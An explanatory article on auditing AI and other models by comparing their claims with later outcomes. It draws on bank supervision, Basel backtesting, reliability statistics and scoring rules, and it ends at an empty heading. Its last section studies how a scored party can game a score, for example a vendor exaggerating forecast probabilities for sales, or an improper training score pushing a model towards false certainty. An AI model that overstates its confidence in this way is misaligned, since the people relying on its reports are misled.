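# Auditing AI Systems by Comparing Their Claims with Outcomes

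## What it means to check a claim against its outcome

An outcome check is one way to audit an AI system. An examiner records what the system, or the company that built it, has claimed, waits until the outcome is known, and compares the two. Weather forecasters have long checked their forecasts this way, and American bank supervisors have for years expected banks to do the same with the models they use for lending and trading. The examiner needs a record of claims and a source of outcomes, but doesn't need to know how the system works. This makes the method attractive for AI systems, whose internal workings are often too complex for anyone to interpret.

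### Claims, outcomes and auditors

A *claim* is a statement definite enough to be judged right or wrong. "Our assistant is reliable" is not a claim until someone says what would count as unreliable. An *outcome* is what someone later observes to have happened, as recorded in a stated source.

An AI system makes a claim when it forecasts an event, answers a question or reports that it has finished a piece of work. Developers also make claims about their systems, for example that a fraud detector catches nine stolen payments in ten. If the detector passes a payment as genuine and the payment turns out to be stolen, the system's claim about that payment was wrong. The developer's claim may still be right, and checking it requires a long run of payments. Two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, made the same distinction in their *Supervisory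 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). They wrote that the purpose of comparing forecasts with results is to test the model, not the individual forecast.

An *audit* is broader. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation that typically assesses compliance with standards fixed beforehand. This definition does not require waiting for an outcome, so an audit may or may not include an outcome check.

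Who does the audit matters too. An organisation's own staff can do it, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders give internal audits little credence, partly because organisations rarely share the results. A *third-party auditor* is neither part of the organisation being audited nor one of its customers. A bank that tests a fraud detector it has bought is a customer, so it isn't a third party. It has good reason to be strict with the vendor, but also some reason to judge its own purchase favourably. *Assurance* is the confidence that an independent examination gives people who rely on a claim, and some audit standards grade it by level.

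### The six steps

A lender might use a model to estimate each applicant's probability of default within twelve months. To check these claims, an examiner has to record them before the outcomes occur, define what counts as default, and decide who records it. The examiner then has to collect the outcomes, score the claims against them, compare the score with a threshold set in advance, and attach a consequence to the result.

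The first step is to record the claims, because they are easy to improve in hindsight. A lender that reconstructs last year's forecasts today may unintentionally use a newer version of the model, which its developers fitted to the same defaults that the forecasts are being checked against. The Federal Reserve and OCC define back-testing, one form of outcome check, as comparing a model's forecasts with what followed over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. That definition excludes the lender's reconstruction. The record also has to be complete. A developer that logs every claim in advance but publishes only the correct ones has not shown how often its system is wrong.

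To check a model's predictions of loan default, someone has to define default, including whether it takes one missed payment or three, and whether a loan that the lender quietly extended counts. If the lender decides such cases after seeing them, the same year of repayments can make the model look good or bad. The choice of record-keeper matters as much as the definition, since a lender whose own staff classify the doubtful loans is judging its own work. When an AI coding assistant reports a job as done, the check depends almost entirely on who decides whether it is done and what test they use.

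Many checks go wrong unnoticed when the outcomes are collected. The lender learns whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the rejected ones would have. Statisticians call the observed outcomes *selective labels* because an earlier decision, often one based on the model itself, determined which outcomes anyone could see. The model could be wrong about every rejected applicant, and the check would find none of those errors.

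Outcomes can also be missing because too little time has passed. Checking a model that forecasts losses over ten years takes at least ten years of outcomes. The Federal Reserve and OCC still wanted banks to back-test such models. They also wanted banks to watch "early warning" measures from shortly after launch, but not as a substitute for back-testing. They asked banks to track the cases in which staff overrule a model, since this record can show whether staff consistently do better than the model. If they do, the model probably needs rebuilding.

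Without a score, people rely on the cases they remember, and one dramatic default can outweigh a thousand ordinary repayments in their judgment. But the choice of score limits what the check can find. Suppose the lender's model ranks its borrowers perfectly from safest to riskiest but doubles every borrower's probability of default. The model would pass a test of ranking but fail a test of absolute accuracy. This is why the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to use a range of tests.

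A score doesn't show whether a model is good enough until someone sets a pass mark. If the lender picks the mark after seeing the result, it can probably choose one that the model meets. Under the 2011 guidance, each bank sets its own mark by deriving an acceptable range of error from how outcomes spread around the predictions. In the Basel backtest of trading-loss models, supervisors set the mark for all banks.

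Finally, a model's failure has to have consequences. The Federal Reserve and OCC said that a bank should redevelop a model if outcomes consistently fell outside the acceptable range. To show that the repair had worked, the bank was to compare the original and adjusted models against the same outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, the bank was to expect further changes or a complete redesign. A check without consequences can still inform an outside reader, but it gives the developer little reason to fix anything.

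### Calibration and the Brier score

Claims stated as probabilities are slightly harder to score, because a single event cannot refute them. If a system makes ten claims at 90% each and seven come true, no individual claim was wrong, since 90% leaves room for a miss. Taken together, though, the claims were overconfident. A system is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability should occur.

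The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, expresses this as a number. Each outcome is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over all the claims. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

For the ten claims at 90%, each of the seven hits contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the three misses contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.50, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.25. Almost all of it comes from the three misses, because squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. A system that states 50% every time also scores 0.25, whatever the outcomes, because each of its gaps is one half. By this measure, the confident system did no better than one that had no information about the claims. If the confident system had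 stated 70% on every claim, the total would have been 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.10, and the score 0.21.

There is a general pattern behind these numbers. If a system states the same probability *p* every time and a fraction *f* of the claims come true, then

Brier score = *f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

The term (*p* − *f*)² is the penalty for poor calibration. For the claims at 90% it is 0.2² = 0.04, which is the difference between 0.25 and 0.21. The remaining term depends only on how often the events happen, so no choice of *p* can reduce it.

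To score below 0.21, a system has to distinguish the more likely claims from the less likely ones. A system that assigns 100% to five of the ten claims, all of which come true, and 40% to the other five, of which two come true, scores 0.12. It is perfectly calibrated, but so is the system that assigns 70% to every claim. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a model can distinguish between cases. A lender's model could assign every applicant the average default rate and be calibrated across the whole group, yet be useless for deciding who gets a loan.

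Ten claims are too few for a real audit, because a system that is right 90% of the time will sometimes get only seven of ten right.

### What outcomes leave out

Bank supervisors call the outcome check *outcomes analysis*, and the Federal Reserve and OCC treated it as only one of three elements of validation.

One is an evaluation of *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data make sense for the intended use. Reviewers can do this before a model has produced any outcomes, and they can look for weaknesses that a good record would hide. A model that predicts defaults, if built and tested in prosperous years, may have an excellent score but be unable to predict defaults in a recession, and the supervisors warned that risk estimates tend to become too optimistic in such periods. One technique is to change the inputs slightly and watch the output. A large jump suggests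 that the model is unstable, even if it has performed well so far.

The other is *ongoing monitoring*, which covers whether the model is running as its developers built it and whether the customers or markets around it have changed. Part of this is benchmarking, in which a bank compares its model's output with another model's. The benchmark is only another prediction, as the Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out, so this comparison doesn't check the model against outcomes. They cautioned banks against being too reassured by a close match. Two models trained on similar data can easily make the same mistakes.

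The principle behind all of this is what the supervisors called *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. In 2011 they said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. The people who use a model every day are often competent enough, but the supervisors did not trust their incentives. Users are less likely to question a result that works to their advantage, and may conclude that a model is safe simply because the decisions based on it have turned out well. This warning applies equally to casual outcome checks, since observing that a model has worked so far leaves out most of the steps of a proper check.

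### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Bankers call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The revised guidance keeps the framework, in which outcomes analysis is a comparison of model outputs with real-world outcomes, alongside conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and effective challenge. The agencies cut much of the detail. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, lists cuts that include the passages on back-testing trading-loss forecasts, running old and adjusted models in parallel, early-warning measures and overrides. Orrick also finds less emphasis on independence.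 The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure, although they still want challengers independent enough to stay objective.

Some of the smaller changes in wording directly affect the six steps. Under the old text, banks should redevelop a model whose outcomes kept falling outside the range. Under the new text, adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted". The old text also included a caution that a model's performance on data set aside during development was no substitute for back-testing. The new section on outcomes analysis drops this caution and lists testing during development as a form of outcomes analysis. A bank could read this as permission to do most of its checking before putting the model into use.

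A bank could also ignore the guidance altogether. The Federal Reserve and its partners state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. There is a case for this lighter approach. Orrick describes complaints that the old guidance had in practice become a set of rules, especially for small community banks, which its drafters never intended. The change does little harm at banks that would check their models carefully anyway, but banks that checked them only because an examiner might ask may now stop.

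The most important line for AI in SR 26-2 is a footnote that excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some autonomy. The agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving". Older kinds of AI remain in scope, so SR 26-2 covers a conventional model that scores loan applicants but not an AI agent that processes the same applications. The agencies still told banks to let their general risk management guide the controls on anything out of scope.

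The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, says the three agencies also planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. There is no clear sign that they had done so by late November 2026, but this does not confirm that they had not. The FDIC did publish its own request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it concerns how the agency examines banks' information technology. According to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from October, all three agencies were also privately asking banks about AI agents, including whether the banks could track and audit the agents' decisions.

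The OCC then issued its own framework for examiners on 4 November 2026. It covers "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI, and is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The framework creates no requirements either, but parts of it resemble an outcome check. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists performance monitoring with metrics and thresholds, which may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance.

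The framework also touches on a difficulty that hardly arose when SR 11-7 was written. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the OCC's point that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary from run to run or a vendor's update changes its behaviour. In terms of the six steps, the examiner has to record which version of the system made each claim, because last quarter's score may otherwise describe a version no longer in use. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) mentions "LLM-as-a-judge" testing, in which one language model grades the output of another. This can be useful, but unless the judge has access to what actually happened, it is benchmarking again, because one model is only assessing another.

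### Process audits and financial audits

A *process audit* examines whether an organisation follows its stated procedures, whatever the results. Banks have both kinds of check, and SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and its partners, distinguishes between them. It says that internal auditors would generally not repeat the work of validating a model. Instead, they evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff carry out its policies. They check that somebody is comparing the forecasts with actual defaults, but generally don't make the comparison themselves.

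A narrow process audit and an outcome check can reach opposite verdicts. For example, one lender might have a complete inventory of models, signed approvals and a model that predicts defaults of 2% when 6% of borrowers default. Another might have hardly any paperwork but a model whose forecasts are accurate year after year. The process audit would pass the first lender and fail the second, while the outcome check would do the reverse. Both verdicts have some merit. The second lender may have been lucky, and without documents nobody will know what to fix when its forecasts become inaccurate. A process audit can also be done on the day a system launches, and it can cover precautions against disasters too rare to wait for.

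An audit that checks whether a developer followed its procedures can be mistaken for one that checks whether the developer's claims are true. The NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reports warnings that AI audits can turn into rote checklist compliance or "audit-washing", in which weak criteria make a system look better than it is. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a trade-union body, told the agency that certifications generally establish only whether a developer followed the guidelines it promised to follow, typically written by the developer or its industry. The NTIA concluded that audits should at the very least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations, along with the controls on it. An auditor cannot do this by reading only policies and meeting minutes.

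Financial audits are different again, because they mostly test statements about the past, for which evidence already exists. A company states that it earned a certain revenue last year and held certain assets on 31 December, and the auditor checks those statements against invoices, bank confirmations and stock counts. Some figures do contain forecasts, such as a bank's allowance for loans that will go bad. The auditor judges whether such an estimate was reasonable given the evidence available at the time, but does not publish a score years later showing how accurate it was.

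AI systems make some claims that can be checked immediately and others that can only be checked later. When an AI agent reports that it has fixed a fault and that all the tests pass, an examiner can rerun the tests the same afternoon. When a model estimates that a borrower has a 4% chance of defaulting within a year, the examiner has to wait until the year ends, and also needs the outcomes of many other borrowers to judge whether the estimate was accurate.

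## How many outcomes it takes to test a claim

The number of outcomes an examiner needs depends mostly on the failure rate the claim allows. If a claim allows a few failures a year, a year of daily records is just about enough to catch a bad model. If it allows one failure in a million uses, the examiner may need more outcomes than the system will ever produce. Bank supervisors worked through the easier case in the 1990s, and software engineers worked on the harder one at about the same time.

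### The Basel backtest

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies estimate each day how much they could lose by the next day, a figure called *value-at-risk*. At a 99% confidence level, a bank claims that its loss will stay within this figure on 99% of days. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, was preparing to let banks base their capital requirements on their own models. A bank whose model understated its risk would then hold too little capital, so the Committee wanted a check that gave banks a reason to keep their models accurate.

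Under the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a supervisor looks at the last 250 trading days, about a year, and counts the *exceptions*, which are days when the bank lost more than the figure from its model. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

Defining the loss was harder. A bank's trading result for the day can include fees and the results of trades made during the day, which the model isn't meant to predict. Steady fee income can hide a faulty model, and a bad trade during the day can cause an exception even when the model is sound. The Committee urged banks to test their models against both their actual results and the results they would have had if they had left the previous evening's positions unchanged. The current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, requires both tests, excludes fees from both,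 and uses whichever count of exceptions is higher. Any day for which a bank can't produce a figure counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by losing records.

If the model is accurate and the days are independent of each other, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. This gives 8.1% for no exceptions and 6.7% for exactly five. A model that covers only 97% of days produces exactly five exceptions in 10.9% of samples. Five exceptions are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely from this bad model as from a good one, which is weak evidence against the bank.

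A supervisor who has to accept or reject the model can make two kinds of mistake. Rejecting an accurate model is a false alarm, which statisticians call a type 1 error. Accepting an inaccurate model is a false pass, or type 2 error. The Basle Committee calculated the probability of both for each possible threshold:

| Supervisor rejects at | False alarm (model covers 99%) | False pass (model covers 98%) | False pass (model covers 97%) | False pass (model covers 95%) |
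|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more exceptions | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A threshold of seven almost never penalizes an accurate model, which covers 99% of days, but it passes more than a third of the models that cover only 97%. The difference matters because, if trading results follow a normal distribution, the 97% model's risk figure is about a fifth lower than the accurate model's.

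More data would reduce both errors. Over 1,000 days, a threshold of 19 exceptions would keep the probability of a false alarm and the probability of passing a 97% model each below 2%. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and the bank may have abandoned the model by then. The Committee wanted regular tests as well as large samples, so it chose to count exceptions every quarter over the most recent twelve months.

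### Three zones instead of one threshold

Since no single threshold kept both errors low, the Committee divided the results into three zones. A bank with zero to four exceptions is in the green zone, where the result alone gives the supervisor no reason to act. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone (amber in the current standard), and a bank with ten or more is in the red zone. The yellow zone begins at five because an accurate model produces five or fewer exceptions at least 95% of the time. The red zone begins at ten because an accurate model produces ten or fewer at least 99.99% of the time.

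In the yellow zone, the supervisor normally raises the bank's capital requirement unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank has to document and explain every exception. If an overseas office reported its positions incorrectly, the model is missing real risks and the penalty should apply. If markets were unusually volatile and nearly every bank's model failed, the model may not need a redesign. The Committee wrote that it did not want to penalize banks solely for bad luck. In the red zone, where an accurate model would land only about three times in 10,000, the penalty is almost automatic.

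The penalty raises the multiplier applied to the capital requirement that the bank's model calculates. In the Basel Committee's current standard, the multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone. It rises to 1.70 for five exceptions, 1.76 for six, 1.83 for seven, 1.88 for eight and 1.92 for nine, and reaches 2.00 in the red zone. The 1996 multipliers ran from 3 to 4 and applied to a different measure of risk, but the increase from green to red was also one third. The Committee based the steps on a rough calculation. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and under a normal distribution the bank would have to raise its risk figure by about 14% to reach 99%. The multiplier for five exceptions is about 13% higher than the green zone multiplier.

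A green result is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a model that covers 98% of days, and so has twice as many exceptions as the bank claims, lands in the green zone 43.9% of the time. The Basel Committee wrote that a green result carries only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model, which is true if the model covers 95% of days. Its *Application guidance* still contains the same reasoning and table of errors.

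### Rare failures and the rule of three

The Basel claim allows a failure on one day in a hundred, but claims about safety usually allow far fewer. Suppose a developer claims that its system makes a dangerous error at most once in a million uses, and an examiner watches *n* independent uses without seeing one. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

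(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim of one in a million, the examiner needs about three million uses without an error. If one error occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the examiner needs about 4.7 million uses in total.

By this standard, even a year without exceptions wouldn't establish the bank's claim of a 1% exception rate. Zero exceptions in 250 days shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1.2%. The Basel backtest can work with 250 days because it treats the bank's claim as true unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. An examiner who instead expects the developer to prove that a system is safe will need much more data.

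Systems that only just meet their claims will also usually fail under this rule. A system with a true error rate of one in a million has a 5% chance of completing three million uses without an error, and a system ten times safer has only a 74% chance. A developer who wants to be confident of passing has to build a system with a much lower error rate than the one claimed.

### Software that must almost never fail

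Aviation regulators have demanded much lower failure rates than one in a million. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the often-quoted requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a system used in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft for 30 years has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

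Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

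Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, an engineer testing one copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but such systems were so expensive that engineers could rarely test more than ten. Even these times are too short, because a test that stops at the first failure gives a very unreliable estimate.

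They found an exception. If a system receives a new input only once a day, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 1.3 years. But someone also has to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulation was realistic and whether they could trust the software that judged the results. If that software catches only half of the errors, the rule of three gives a bound of 6/*n* for a clean record instead of 3/*n*. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can collect.

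Other engineers have taken a similar middle position. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level but recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

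### How far an automated car must drive

In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. If they killed no one, they would have to drive 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the human death rate. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

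The cars would need much longer if some deaths occurred. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human one, a test would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If the cars were only 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles.

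Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the human death rate is known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because car makers built safer vehicles. Automated cars that were safer than human drivers when a test began might no longer be safer by the end. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. People can still compare the crash records of automated cars already in service with those of human drivers.

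### Correlated failures and replaced models

All of these calculations assume that outcomes are independent. The Basle Committee called this the primary assumption behind its count of exceptions, but said it can fail when markets change abruptly. A model with outdated estimates can then produce many exceptions in a few weeks, all for the same reason. The Committee let supervisors treat ten such exceptions differently from ten unrelated ones, but only under "the most extraordinary circumstances".

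The problem is likely to be worse for AI systems, because thousands of organizations may run the same model. If it misreads a certain kind of invoice, it will misread that invoice for every customer, and a million uses without such an invoice will reveal nothing about the fault. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for data of this kind. If *n* uses fall into groups of *m* similar ones, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

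*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent uses. A million uses in groups of 1,000, with a correlation of only 0.01, are worth about 91,000. After a clean record, the upper bound on the error rate would then be about 33 in a million instead of 3 in a million.

Adding a backup system helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions together improved reliability, but much less than if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that inputs that are difficult for one team's program tend to be difficult for another's.

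Developers may also replace a model before enough outcomes have arrived. If customers use a model 10,000 times a day, a test that needs three million uses takes 300 days. A developer that releases a new version every six months will not finish the test on any version. It could count the old version's record towards the new one, but only by assuming that the change made nothing worse. Littlewood and Strigini would not assume this even of a bug fix in safety-critical software, because a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. They thought the only way to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure.

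Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because testers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command-and-control system in which, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system was then expected to run before failing again. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The system had become more reliable, but each further improvement took proportionally more testing.

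### The forecaster's dilemma

When disasters are rare, judging forecasters only on the cases where one occurred rewards those who exaggerate the risk. Suppose 100 of the next 1,000 days are risky, each with a 30% chance of a disaster, and the other 900 are safe. A careful forecaster assigns 30% to each risky day and 0% to the rest. An alarmist assigns 90% to every day. If 30 disasters occur, all on risky days, the alarmist scores better on those 30 days, with a Brier score of 0.01 against the careful forecaster's 0.49. Over all 1,000 days, however, the careful forecaster scores 0.021 and the alarmist 0.786.

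A forecaster who knows that people will check forecasts only after disasters does best by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues named this the *forecaster's dilemma* in 2017. They recommend scoring rules that put more weight on the extreme part of each forecast but still score every case. An auditor who works from a list of AI incidents has the same problem, because the list leaves out false alarms. It also leaves out the uses in which nothing went wrong, so the auditor can't calculate a failure rate from it.

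### Making more of scarce outcomes

When disasters are too rare to test a claim, auditors can count less serious events, which happen more often. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to an engineers' mailing list replying to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars, so the crash rate may be the more important measure. By his reading of RAND's graph, a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each.

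That figure assumes no crashes at all, though, and Google's cars had already had 11 in about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 65 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement in reported crashes, far fewer than the 11 billion needed for deaths. The weakness of counting crashes instead of deaths is that automated cars may crash differently from human drivers. If they have fewer minor collisions but the same number of fatal ones, their crash record will make them look safer than they are. Near-misses of any kind likewise help only if they have roughly the same causes as the disasters.

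Examiners can also pool outcomes across users. People may use a popular AI model three million times in a day, more than any single customer could observe in years. Pooling works best when users differ, since a thousand customers with the same kind of work mostly repeat the same test. Users also have to share the failures they find, and someone still has to determine which of the three million answers were wrong.

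Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier evidence, such as the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini preferred these methods but found that they helped less than one might hope. In a simple version of their model, an observer who begins with a median expected time to failure of *b* hours, then sees *t*₀ hours without failure, ends with a median of *b* + *t*₀. If the requirement is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the observer must start with a median of 999,000 hours. Almost all of the final confidence comes from the prior belief, so an auditor has to examine the grounds for that belief more closely than the test.

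A developer's track record rarely provides such strong grounds. If *n* earlier products made by the same method all met their target, an observer who began with no opinion should put the probability that the next one will meet it at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of failure. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Combining a good track record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but they did not expect a dramatic improvement.

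The Basle Committee knew that its backtest could not catch every bad model without raising many false alarms. It still preferred a clear rule, "though limited and imperfect", to pure judgement or to a standard that gave banks no incentive to improve. That choice seems right for claims that allow frequent failures, where even a weak test will eventually catch a very bad model. For claims about rare disasters, a rule that only counts failures would pass almost everything, so the examiner also needs other evidence. The error rates in the Committee's table hold only if banks report their risks and losses honestly, and researchers later found reason to doubt that they do.

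## When the party being scored acts strategically

Anyone who knows how an examiner will score a claim can choose the claim to get a better score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that American weather forecasters could often work out how different forecasts would affect their scores more easily than they could analyse the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion.

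### Scores that reward honest forecasts

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, and *strictly proper* if anything else they could state has a worse expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The expected Brier score follows the earlier formula for repeated claims, with the belief *q* in place of the observed frequency:

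(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

A forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* and states *p* expects a Brier score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*, so honesty is the only optimal strategy. For example, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%.

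Some scores that look just as reasonable reward exaggeration. If the examiner used the plain gap between probability and outcome instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) warns that skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. It also suggests using strictly proper scores to fit statistical models. This matters for AI because developers train models to optimize a score, and an improper one can push a model towards false certainty even if nobody intends to deceive.

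Even a proper score guarantees honesty only if the forecaster cares only about the score. Suppose a vendor believes its system will succeed with probability *q*, and states a probability *p*. It pays a penalty of *k* dollars times its Brier score, but also earns *b* dollars times *p* in sales, because customers prefer a system that promises a high probability of success. The vendor then does best by stating *p* = *q* + *b*/(2*k*). If *b* is $10,000 and *k* is $100,000, the vendor will exaggerate by five percentage points.

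Adding a pass mark to a proper score can also remove the incentive to forecast honestly. If a system has to score below 0.05 on a single event, an honest forecast of 70% always fails, because it scores 0.09 at best. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens, so by the system's own estimate it has a 70% chance of passing. This gamble works less well over many claims, because luck averages out.

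### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration is much easier to fake than a good Brier score. A forecaster can be well calibrated by always stating the *base rate*, the long-run frequency of the event, even though this doesn't distinguish one day from another. On ten forecasts that Brier published, the forecasters scored 0.095 (0.19 on his original scale, which runs to 2). Stating the actual frequency of rain, 30%, every time would have scored a worse 0.21.

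A strict calibration test can pass the worse of two forecasters and fail the better one. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) adds a second forecaster, who says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but has a better Brier score than the first, 0.01 against 0.25.

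A forecaster can be calibrated without even knowing the base rate. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, but sees each day's outcome before making the next forecast, can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

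Hart's proof uses a game between the forecaster and a rainmaker, who decides each day whether it rains and wants the forecaster to look bad. Suppose the rainmaker had to reveal his strategy in advance, including the odds of any coin he planned to toss. The forecaster could then announce the true probability of rain each day, rounded to the nearest ten percentage points, and would be calibrated to within about ten points after enough days. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy revealed in advance. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games with finitely many strategies, then implies that the forecaster has a single randomized strategy that does equally well on average without knowing what the rainmaker will do.

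The forecaster has to randomize. If it followed a fixed rule, a rainmaker who knew the rule could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and every forecast would miss the observed frequency by at least 50 points. The guarantee also takes a long time to hold. Hart proves that *N*³ days are enough for an average calibration error of at most 1/*N*, which means 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points but a million days, or about 2,700 years, for one point. Real weather doesn't react to forecasts, so a forecaster can usually become calibrated much faster by always forecasting the base rate.

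Calibrated forecasts have some value even when the forecaster knows nothing. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that people who act on them will not regret it in one specific sense. They could not have done noticeably better by switching to some other action on all the days with a given forecast. The paper also shows that a calibrated procedure stays calibrated under every bounded proper score, so an examiner can't expose an ignorant forecaster by measuring calibration with a different score.

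### Why stricter tests can fail too

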